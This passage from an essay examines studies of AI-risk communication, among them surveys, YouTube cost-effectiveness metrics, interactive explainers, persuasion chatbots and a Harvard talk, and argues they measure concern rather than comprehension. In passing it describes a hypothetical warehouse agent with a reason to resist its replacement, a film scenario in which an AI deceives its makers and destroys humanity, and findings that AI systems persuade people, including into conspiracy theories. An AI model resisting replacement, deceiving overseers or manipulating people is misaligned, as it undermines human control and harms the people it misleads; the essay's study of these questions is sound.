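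The first study consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each. Everyone in a survey saw the same item, such as a Vox article that set out the case in 500 words, a video of Elon Musk's warnings or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the question about the three events, 40% of people on average added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item.

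The 40% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted people who moved AI up the list as affected and everyone else, including those who moved it down, as unaffected. By the same rule, AI Impacts could have counted the readers who raised their estimates and ignored those who lowered them. It is also unsurprising that people who have just read about AI and extinction think of AI when asked about extinction, which Owen could do after his film.

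The rise in the average estimate is better evidence, since it includes people whose estimates fell. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the articles and videos. The surveys included open-ended questions, and the researchers used the answers to interpret changes of opinion. Scoring those answers on whether they included the steps of the argument would have given some evidence about comprehension.

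Videos raised estimates by about 4.8 points more than articles did, a statistically significant difference. Several of the videos featured Musk or Stephen Hawking, so the speakers' fame, rather than the video format, may explain most of the difference. A fair test would give some people a video and others its transcript.

One reader of the study disliked counting newly frightened people as a success, and suggested asking instead whether society should fund research to make AI safer. That question wouldn't treat fear as a success, but it would still measure agreement rather than understanding.

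### The follow-up on news items

In the second study, the Observatory tested seven news items from CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time and Fox News, again showing each to 50 people. Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Estimates of extinction risk rose too. A Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for AI development to be shut down raised the average estimate by 11 points. Another Time article, by the Observatory's founder Otto Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4.

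The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of people who saw items from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time had some trust in the outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News. For most items from the trusted outlets, 48% to 52% of people moved towards AI on the list of extinction events, compared with about 30% for the two Fox items.

In groups of 50, the difference between 48% and 30% is nine people. The content also differed. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while CNN's was an interview in which Stuart Russell explained why experiments must pause. People may have responded to Russell's reasons rather than the logo. On estimates of extinction risk, the Fox video did about as well as The Economist, which doesn't fit the idea about trust, as the Observatory acknowledges. Showing people the same article under different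 logos would test whether the logo matters.

Longer articles also seemed to do better, though a handful of articles is weak evidence of a pattern. If the pattern is real, the extra length didn't put people off, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the argument in full. But paid survey participants have a reason to finish a long article that ordinary readers of a news site don't have.

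### Three minutes of reading

Conversations with friends and family had led Wilson to think that people are sceptical because they don't understand what the risks are, so he wanted to find out which explanation worked best. He picked four short texts: one on how many experts are worried, one on instrumental convergence and systems that take goals literally, one comparing humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire adults to run a company, and a story in which people gradually lose control. He tried them on 20 friends and relatives, then on 80 people recruited through Prolific. On average, people spent three minutes on the whole survey, including the questions.

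After reading, 79% said they were at least slightly more concerned and 81% that they were more supportive of regulating AI. The design doesn't support Wilson's description of this as a definitive finding that short explanations can influence concern. He asked people only whether the reading had changed their concern, not how concerned they were beforehand, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more" and only one was "less". People are poor judges of how far something has changed their minds, and many will pick "slightly more concerned" out of politeness. A control group that read about something else for three minutes and answered the same question would have shown how many did so.

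On a scale where 1 means slightly more concerned and 3 much more, the texts scored as follows:

| Text | Average change in concern |
|---|---|
| Story about gradual loss of control | 1.88 |
| Experts are worried | 1.52 |
| Eight-year-old with a company | 1.36 |
| Literal goals and instrumental convergence | 1.24 |

Differences this large could easily arise by chance with about 25 people per text (p = 0.18). If they held up in a bigger study, they would count against the assumption that the best explanation also persuades best, because the text on instrumental convergence came last. That text contains most of step three, and its readers might well have done better than the others on the question about the warehouse agent. Wilson believed that misunderstanding causes scepticism, but he couldn't check this because he didn't measure understanding.

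### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

Some critics of AI risk warnings worry that people will believe them. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this benefits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts the public from these harms.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, on a single topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split between the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

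The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe. People who read them rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than people who read nothing in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. These shifts are small, but the comparison group makes them far more trustworthy than the larger shifts in the earlier studies. Ratings of AI's capability of causing present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase was no longer significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments.

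One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The p-value for that difference implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for the outcome they measured.

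But people who rate each risk on a separate scale can say they are worried about all of them, as they can in polls that don't ask them to choose between risks. Newspapers, regulators and funders do have to choose, because their space, time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people had read the headlines, whereas critics are concerned about the effect of years of coverage.

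According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the experiments also show that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems. Their ratings of the two kinds of risk did form separate clusters. This is a modest sort of understanding, because someone can know that extinction and biased hiring software are different subjects without knowing how either would come about, and people are unlikely to learn that from five headlines.

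### How funders put a value on a video

Few makers of videos about AI risk run experiments, but they all know how many people clicked. Austin Chen works on Manifund, the crowdfunding website, where videos about AI safety have been among the most popular projects. He wanted better estimates of what they achieve. In September 2025 he and Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants there, proposed a measure in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They presented it as early work on a "GiveWell for AI Safety", after the organisation that compares global health charities by how much good they do per dollar. The measure is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

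quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The other three are ratings:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for someone with more influence or more chance of working on the problem. Abramovitch expects most audiences to fall between 1 and 10, and would rate an audience consisting only of the American president at a billion.
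- Message fidelity is how well the intended message gets through and how important it is. The standard of comparison is the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. If a rater would swap ten minutes of some video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.1.
- Message alignment runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how close the message is to the one the rater most wants to spread. A video that called for AI development to go as fast as possible would get −1 from someone who wanted the opposite.

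*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film from 2024 about television writers who need a plot about superintelligence, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 minutes watching. If a rater scores it 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, the adjusted total is 4,563,000 × 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 9,126,000 minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize, and if it cost roughly that much to make, it produced about 456 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300. Advertising on YouTube would yield about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

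### The dispute over short clips

A channel can look cost-effective or wasteful depending on its fidelity rating. Michaël Trazzi, who makes a podcast about AI safety, also posts short clips on TikTok, mostly cut from other people's interviews. Abramovitch rated their fidelity at 0.1 because he thought such clips get a message across poorly. Trazzi rated it at 0.9, replying that most of the viewing time came from clips of two to four minutes, which he considered crisper than an average minute of podcast.

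Another commenter found a rating of 0.9 hard to imagine for anything on TikTok, where people scroll idly through videos. Trazzi answered that about 217,000 people had watched his most popular clip to the end. He then noticed that Abramovitch had given a well-regarded podcast only 0.5. He didn't want to claim his clips were better than the podcast, so he halved his rating to 0.45 and agreed that 0.9 had been far too high.

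People had spent 4,150,000 minutes watching the clips, at a cost of about $26,000 including Trazzi's time. With his ratings of 3 for the audience and 0.75 for alignment, the three fidelity ratings give these results:

| Fidelity | Adjusted minutes | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Abramovitch) | 933,750 | 36 |
| 0.45 (Trazzi, revised) | 4,201,875 | 162 |
| 0.9 (Trazzi, at first) | 8,403,750 | 323 |

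Raters placed the same clips, with the same viewers, far below the range for good channels, just inside it or above it. Fidelity means how well an audience receives a message, but nobody in the dispute had asked any viewers what the message was. Each rater watched some or all of the material and judged how much a viewer would take in. Raters who already know the argument can't judge this well, because they can fill in whatever a clip leaves out.

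A researcher could base the rating on a test by randomly assigning people to watch ten minutes of clips, Miles's videos or something unrelated, and then asking them all about the warehouse agent. If the clips improved scores by 0.3 points over the unrelated video and Miles's videos improved them by 1.2, the clips' fidelity would be 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. The importance of the message would still be a matter of opinion, so it would need a separate rating.

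Abramovitch presented his numbers as judgements and published a spreadsheet in which other people could enter their own. Chen wrote that he didn't expect anyone to agree about quality.

### Objections to counting minutes

The supposedly objective figures for viewer minutes per dollar were also revised or disputed. Abramovitch first listed the TikTok clips at 18, but the figure rose to 160 with Trazzi's own records. Miles wrote that the post overstated his funding more than threefold and left out the videos he had made for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that it had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Part of that disagreement is about method, because Abramovitch counted the value of unpaid time as a cost so that creators would not look more cost-effective simply by not paying themselves.

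Michael Dickens, one of the commenters, objected that minutes have diminishing returns, and suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, TikTok came first with 217, the next channel had 36, and Miles had 7. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting under a minute. He thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and said he would prefer five or six million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. The first option totals 300 to 360 million minutes and the second 200 million, so even he seems to value each minute of a two-minute view somewhat more than each minute of an hour-long one.

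The first few articles or videos someone sees might each add more to their understanding than the one before, until returns diminish, because someone who has heard only the early steps of the loss-of-control argument can't yet follow it to its conclusion. Trazzi listened to an interview with the authors behind *AI 2027*, a forecasting group's scenario in which AI development gets out of control within a few years. He also read the text, watched two videos about it and edited clips of further interviews, and still felt he was missing much of the background research. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, he concludes that people need a great deal of repeated exposure to understand such arguments fully. This is one person's impression, but it fits what teachers find in most subjects. If he is right, a short clip might be useful mainly as an introduction. In *Why I'm posting AI safety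 related clips on TikTok*, he sees a case that short videos get too little attention, but concedes that many of the potentially influential people on TikTok probably watch YouTube too.

Trazzi's main complaint is that viewer minutes are the wrong measure if funders want people to act. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video about how viewers could email their political representatives in 17 seconds. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and, according to Trazzi, led to far fewer emails. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act.

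Emails are at least something viewers do, unlike minutes or ratings. But they measure political mobilisation, and a video can get people to act without explaining anything to them. Owen and Ruth could each send an email in seventeen seconds. A funder who paid per email would also give creators a reason to cut the explanation and get to the link sooner.

Other commenters questioned what viewer minutes achieve. One compared them to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out, when what matters is how many people avoid malaria. Another, who makes films that ask viewers to choose between answers, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on what viewers learned, so the measure shows the cost of getting people to watch but not the effect of watching. Abramovitch accepted that viewer minutes are an imperfect measure of engagement and expected later work to go further.

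Barten, from the Observatory, suggested using surveys instead. He had calculated from his organisation's studies that 22% of people lastingly change their minds after seeing an item. He applied this figure to the circulation of the newspapers that had carried its articles, and estimated that 1.8 million people had changed their minds. He warned that the circulation figures were probably too high. A bigger problem is that the 22% comes from people who were paid to read an article, and most people who buy a newspaper skip most of it.

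### What a successful channel knows about its viewers

AI in Context is the video channel of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The channel's team expected its first long video, on the *AI 2027* scenario, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By the end of 2025, it had 8.9 million. The second, about the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million. Including staff time, the videos cost roughly $160,000 and $174,000. People spent 1.4 million hours watching the first, so it cost 11 cents per hour watched, or a dollar for every 525 unadjusted minutes.

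The team acknowledges that they can learn little from this. They lack good data on who watches the videos and whether watching changes what anyone does. They think an hour of viewing is probably worth less than an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website, since viewers pay less attention and are less likely to be the people they want to reach. Their estimates range from a third as much to a three-hundredth as much. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the head of the team replied that they had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact they were having.

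The average viewer watched 29% of the first video, or about ten minutes, which is long for online video and several times longer than Wilson's readers spent. It is harder to tell what people got from it. Many of the comments praise the lighting and the presenter. One critic complained that the video told a story instead of making an argument, and another that it left out how heavily the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. The second omission directly affects comprehension, because viewers who don't know which parts are guesses can't say where the forecast might fail. But the team thinks the story kept people watching, and people wouldn't learn from a careful argument either if they didn't finish it.

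### The attempt to calibrate the measure

The Berkeley student who wanted to show AI safety videos to small groups hoped to connect the viewer-minute formula to viewers' curiosity and comprehension. The plan, posted on Manifund, was to hold eight 90-minute sessions with ten people each, observe their curiosity and comprehension, and compare these with YouTube's figures, such as how often people click on a video or return to it. The three raters would score material from about 50 videos. A funder could then estimate understanding from YouTube data alone. The budget was $14,800, including $11,000 for the sessions.

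The proposal was the only plan in the debate that involved observing viewers. Eighty viewers are enough to find out whether a set of questions works, but hardly enough to calibrate a formula. If each session showed a different video, each video would have ten viewers, all willing to spend an evening on AI safety in Berkeley. The proposal also describes no comparison group or method for testing comprehension.

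The project got less than half of the money. Manifund records show four donations, of $5,000, $1,000 (from Chen himself), $50 and $10, and a withdrawal of $6,000 some months later. By January 2026 the student had moved on to research on the governance of computing power. No results seem to have appeared, and it is unclear whether any of the sessions took place.

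## Interactive explainers, films and chatbots

People can watch a whole video about AI risk without noticing that they have misunderstood it. If the video stops and asks what an AI agent will do next, a viewer who guesses wrong finds out at once. To work out an answer, the viewer also has to connect the steps of the argument rather than leave that to the narrator.

In 2004 Catherine Crouch, Eric Mazur and colleagues reported on whether students learn more from a physics demonstration if they predict the result first. In an introductory course at Harvard, some classes watched a demonstration, some predicted the result before watching, and some saw no demonstration. On a later test, about 22% of the students who had seen no demonstration could explain the physics correctly, compared with 24% of those who had only watched and 30% of those who had predicted first. Watching alone taught students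 almost nothing about why the result occurred, and most of those who predicted first still couldn't explain it.

The education researchers Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie have a more general theory, called ICAP, that people learn more when they produce their own ideas than when they only receive or handle someone else's. On this view, a reader who drags a slider to see what happens will learn less than one who first works out what the slider should do.

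To test this for AI risk, a researcher would randomly assign people to an interactive explanation, the same explanation without the interaction, or no explanation, and then ask them transfer questions. The researcher should also record how long people spend, because making predictions takes time and the extra time might explain a better score.

### An experiment with interactive articles

Zhao and colleagues used this design to teach other AI topics through four interactive articles that Google calls Explorables. The articles cover diversity, fairness, language models and how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions. In the article on datasets, readers change how the data is sorted into categories and see how this changes an AI system's classifications. None of them covers loss of control.

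The study had 605 participants, all US adults, each assigned one topic. Of these, 200 used the interactive article, 201 read a PDF of its text and 204 got no tutorial. Everyone answered two multiple-choice questions about one scenario beforehand and two about a different scenario afterwards. One question in each pair asked what might go wrong and the other what to do about it. For the diversity topic, for example, the first scenario was a hiring system trained on ten years of résumés, and the second was an algorithm that flags suspected sham marriages.

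Most groups improved. These are the average scores on two of the topics:

| Topic | Interactive article | PDF | No tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 69% to 81% | 60% to 74% | 63% to 71% |
| Fairness | 47% to 77% | 41% to 70% | 39% to 75% |

The interactive group's score on datasets rose from 53% to 67%, but people without a tutorial gained almost as much. Scores on language models fell in all three groups.

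The biggest improvement in the table, 36 points, was among people who had been taught nothing about fairness, most likely because the second set of questions was easier. One question in the first scenario, about microphones that locate gunshots, asked people to pick the false statement out of four. Average scores were between 21% and 32%, about what guessing would produce, and some people may have missed the word "false". The matching question in the second scenario, about software that rates delivery drivers, asked which statements were true, and average scores were between 69% and 77%. Everyone seems to have seen the two scenarios in the same order, so an easier second scenario would look like learning. A harder second scenario could likewise explain the fall in scores on language models, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the subject being less intuitive.

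Comparing the groups with one another avoids this problem, because they all faced the same change in difficulty. After adjusting for initial scores, Zhao and colleagues found that people who used the interactive article scored about 1 percentage point higher than people who read the PDF (p = .642) and about 4 points higher than people with no tutorial (p = .127). Neither difference is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap runs from roughly 9 points in favour of the interactive article to 1 point against it.

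Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations effectively improve AI literacy, based mainly on the gains within the interactive group, but people with no tutorial made much of the same progress. The experiment doesn't show that interaction is useless, though, because the test left little room for a good lesson to raise scores. It had only two questions per scenario, and some of the wrong answers were easy to reject, such as the claim that human supervision is unnecessary.

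The interactive articles raised people's confidence in their AI literacy on all four topics. For language models, self-ratings rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 even though test scores fell. How much people clicked and scrolled was mostly only weakly related to how much they improved.

### Equal scores as evidence of transfer

After the tutorial, people also answered questions on the three topics they had not been assigned. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that people who could apply what they had learned more widely would do about as well on those topics as on their assigned topic. In the interactive group, the gap was not significant for datasets (p = .93), fairness (p = .16) or language models (p = .96), which the researchers took as a sign of effective transfer.

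This is weak evidence. Each of these groups had only about 50 people, so a real gap could easily have failed to reach significance. Someone who learned nothing and answered every question with the same general caution would also score about equally on all the topics. In one group without a tutorial, people assigned to datasets scored almost the same on that topic as on the others, so by the researchers' standard they had transferred knowledge that nobody had taught them. They had done better on their own topic at spotting problems and worse at choosing remedies, and the two differences cancelled out.

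Comparing people who had a tutorial with people who had none on the other topics is more informative. The interactive group did not score significantly higher than the PDF group (p = .19), but it scored higher than the group without a tutorial (p = .001), which is the study's best evidence that the interactive articles taught people something. However, the analysis controlled for people's scores on their own topic, which can distort the comparison because the tutorials may have changed those scores. It would also be odd for an article to help more with subjects it doesn't cover than with its own.

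### Simulating the loss-of-control argument

An interactive article about step three could let readers use a slider to set how long the warehouse agent's task lasts, predict whether the agent has a reason to delay its replacement, and then run the simulation. A second slider could control how strongly the agent has learned to accept being switched off. By moving both, readers could see when the agent's reason to resist disappears and when its learned acceptance outweighs that reason.

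A simulated agent does what its author programmed, whereas the outcome of a physics demonstration depends on physical laws. Readers would therefore learn what the argument implies, but not whether real AI systems behave that way. The author would need to tell them this and add that the right setting for the second slider is disputed.

### Films that ask the audience to choose

Martin Percy makes interactive films, including several that teach people to resuscitate someone whose heart has stopped. In his two-hour workshop *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?*, the audience watches four ten-minute films, votes on questions about AI and discusses them. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, funded the workshop as part of the Inclusive AI Project.

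At the start and end of each session, participants say whether AI is as important as the internet, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of humans. Percy writes in *AI Basics* that the Industrial Revolution usually comes first both times. The internet usually comes second at the start, but the evolution of humans overtakes it by the end. People mostly left his earlier workshops on climate change with the opinions they came with, so he thinks this shift shows that many people have yet to make up their minds about AI.

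These votes measure opinion, which may have shifted only because other participants seemed worried. Percy also reports that 92% of participants in sessions at Cornell University said they understood AI significantly better, but this is a self-rating, and the sessions had no comparison group. The workshop spends more time on discussion than on the films, so the films may have contributed little even if understanding did improve.

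In *The Race to Superintelligence*, Percy describes an interactive version of the *AI 2027* scenario for YouTube, in which viewers choose whether the United States should "win the race" against China or "slow down". Choosing to win leads to an AI system destroying humanity, while slowing down leads to a much better, though still risky, future. Percy planned to show the film to 100 people and an otherwise identical version without choices to another 100, then test their recall, understanding of AI safety concepts and attitudes, both initially and after six months. Manifund lists the $24,375 project as not funded, with $0 raised, and no results seem to have appeared.

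The design was good for isolating the effect of making choices, but it was small. With 100 people per version, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and some people would not have come back after six months. Percy also hoped for 880 "conscious AI safety decisions" per 1,000 viewers, which assumed that everyone still watching at each decision point would choose. This figure counts clicks, which don't show whether viewers understood the risk. A viewer who clicks "win the race" and sees humanity destroyed has learned that this choice leads to disaster, but may not know why the AI turned on people. It would be better to pause just before the AI deceives its makers and ask viewers what it would gain by doing so.

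Percy has better evidence for his resuscitation films. He reports that six months after using one, people performed CPR 29% better than people trained face to face. But CPR has a correct procedure, and the film lets people rehearse the decisions they would make in an emergency. Someone learning an argument about AI needs to practise thinking it through, including the reasons for rejecting it.

### Explainers with recall questions

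Asking readers what they remember is a simpler kind of interaction. Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (2024) is a three-part illustrated introduction to AI safety with optional flashcards after each section. The cards use spaced repetition, in which readers answer the same questions at longer and longer intervals. Case offers them to people who enjoy an article but have forgotten all of it two weeks later.

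One reader thought flashcards were wrong for the series because they help people memorise terms, while much of the series argues for taking AI safety seriously. Someone trying to judge that argument may find them distracting. This is a fair objection to a card that asks for the definition of instrumental convergence. A card could instead ask about the warehouse agent whose only task is the Thursday delivery. Readers would have to reason about the answer the first time, but might simply remember it by the third, so the author would need to keep changing the case.

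No retention figures for Case's series seem to have been published. The best data on the format come from *Quantum Country*, an online textbook on quantum computing that Andy Matuschak wrote with the physicist Michael Nielsen. It has recall questions built into the text and sends readers back to them later. In one experiment, the authors left nine questions out of the text for some readers and asked them only afterwards. Matuschak, in *In-essay Quantum Country prompts boost performance on first repetition*, gives these results:

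| | Questions in the text | Questions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct out of 9 after five days | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Correct after a month: two hardest questions | 71% and 68% | 42% |
| Correct after a month: easiest question | 91% | 89% |

Practice made a large difference on hard questions but almost none on the easy one. The one-month figures compare readers from two separate experiments, and those who had the questions in the text also had make-up sessions, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the built-in questions. The readers had also chosen to study quantum computing and kept coming back to review it.

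The format may work less well for arguments about AI. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, Matuschak finds strong evidence that people who complete the reviews remember what they read, but no evidence yet that this carries over to other subjects. For 97% of the questions in *Quantum Country*, more than half of readers answered correctly while reading. Accuracy was much lower for several non-technical essays, and readers forgot the worst questions more than 70% of the time, according to Matuschak's *It's particularly difficult to write consistently-remembered prompts for non-technical mnemonic texts*. A question in mathematics often has one natural answer, but a reader may understand an essay's point and still fail to reproduce the author's wording. Matuschak also notes in his *Log* that recall rates are a misleading proxy for what he wants the format to achieve.

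### Chatbots that answer objections

A chatbot can ask readers where they are stuck, which a writer has to guess. It could tell Owen that the argument doesn't depend on robots wanting revenge, and give a software engineer a more technical account of how training can go wrong. If someone asks why nobody would just unplug the system, it can answer that objection and skip the steps the person already follows.

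In *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, Samin (2025) describes persuading people in person, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He listens for what they are missing and tries to explain it in a way they will find intuitive. He and his colleagues then built a chatbot to do the same. He explains in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk-pilling" means convincing people that AI threatens human existence) that the chatbot asks users for their age, profession and reason for doubting that AI is likely to kill everyone. He estimates that around a third of its answers are basically perfect.

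Users can rate an answer from 0, for "Not at all" helpful, to 10, for "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46. The scale mixes explanation with persuasion, so someone who came to understand the argument but still rejected it would have no clear rating to choose. One person gave a zero because they were already convinced. In a later comment on the same post, Samin worries that people who leave ratings may not be typical of the chatbot's users.

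Another user told the chatbot that developing AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop. The chatbot kept trying to persuade them that all six were loaded, though the user already accepted the danger and disagreed only about how certain it was. A developer of a competing chatbot thought Samin's explained things well but focused more on convincing people than on understanding what they were saying. A good teacher needs to understand what people are saying, because the same objection can come from someone who has found a weakness in a later step of the argument or someone who has never heard an earlier one.

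### Chatbots that change minds

AI systems are very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human, without being told which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary people managed and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions.

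The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI replies to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the AI systems did no better than coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

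This is evidence that people changed their minds, but it also gives some reason to doubt that their understanding changed. People who heard more inaccurate claims were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more accurate ones. A chatbot could probably worry Owen a great deal by giving him 37 separate facts about AI, but he might still be unable to explain how one step of the argument leads to the next. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

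Studies of conspiracy theories show even more clearly that people can be persuaded without understanding a subject better. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory by answering their own reasons for it, and Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that the change lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which AI systems convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. If a chatbot can move people in both directions, we can't tell from a change of mind alone whether they understand the subject better.

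### Chatbots as teachers

Some evidence suggests that people learn facts from chatbots. In randomised experiments with 2,858 people in the UK, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to an AI system improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. They measured whether people believed true statements and rejected false ones. This is closer to measuring comprehension than asking whether people agree with a policy, but it doesn't test whether they can follow an argument.

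What people learn from a chatbot also depends on how it helps them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. Students who got hints did even better in practice, and on the exam they did about as well as those who had practised without AI. A chatbot that fully answers every objection about AI risk may likewise leave people relying on it to answer the next one.

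No trial of AI dialogues about AI risk seems to have tested comprehension. Such a trial could use the comparison groups from *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which some people had a dialogue with an AI system, some received a single message tailored to them, and some chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject. Comparing the dialogue with the single message would show what the back-and-forth adds to tailoring. A researcher could add a group whose chatbot has people predict what the warehouse agent will do before it explains anything. Everyone would then answer the questions about the agent a week later without the chatbot, since people can seem to understand while they have a chatbot's help, as the students in Turkey did.

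## Public talks, deliberation and long exchanges of argument

The conversations in which AI systems changed people's minds about British policy usually took about 14 minutes. Other formats give people much longer to consider an argument and the objections to it. A public talk takes about an hour, a deliberative poll takes a weekend or more, and one project had AI risk sceptics argue with worried experts for eight weeks.

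### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

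*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom answered the same questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% reflects a move of only one range. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

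People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to engage with the objections. That may be true, but the 20% is two people, and the others may already have heard the arguments. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when someone whose estimate had just jumped might conclude that they hadn't known much before.

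For the people who had heard a little, Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1. Nine of the 15 changed their answers, all upward. A coin that always lands heads is 2⁹, or 512, times as likely as a fair coin to produce nine heads in a row. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the shift. But the ratio would be the same whether the shift was caused by the arguments, the speaker's manner, or a wish to give the expected answer.

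Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who chose to attend a talk with a provocative title were not typical, that many attendees didn't complete both surveys, and that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after the talk. They also warn that one event with one speaker may not represent others. The audience was already worried, since 93% agreed with the CAIS statement beforehand. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote up the results.

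None of the questions tested comprehension, but people rated their confidence in their estimates. Confidence rose by 0.30 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little before. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sense of greater clarity.

Confidence is not a reliable measure of comprehension, because it can rise for other reasons. A newcomer might feel surer because a speaker who had written a book on the subject sounded sure, or because the rest of the room seemed to agree. Rozenblit and Keil's students became less sure when they had to explain things, but nobody at Harvard had to. Better comprehension might even lower confidence, since someone who grasped Kestin's point about language models would have a new reason to doubt that training goes wrong in the way Soares described.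 The top of the confidence scale was labelled "firm, unchangeable view", which would be a poor goal for an hour's lesson. Asking people to write down one of Kestin's objections and Soares's reply to it would have taken a few more minutes and shown much more about what they understood.

### From raw opinion to considered judgement

Opinions that change in an hour may also change back. The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich (1992), in *How Public Opinion Really Works*, argued that public opinion on a complex issue takes at least ten years to mature, and that a poll can't be interpreted without knowing how far the process has got. He described seven stages, which he grouped into three phases:

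| Phase | Stages | American opinion on health care in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness raising | 1. Becoming aware of the issue; 2. feeling that it is urgent | 79% thought the system was in crisis |
| Working through | 3. Discovering the choices; 4. wishful thinking; 5. weighing the choices | 91% thought everyone should get care as good as a millionaire's, but few had faced the cost |
| Resolution | 6. Taking a stand intellectually; 7. accepting it morally and emotionally | Not reached |

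Politicians get into trouble when they mistake an early stage of public opinion for a late one. In 1988, 69% of older Americans supported a programme to cover catastrophic medical costs. Congress assumed they would pay higher premiums for it, passed the law, and had to repeal it a year and a half later.

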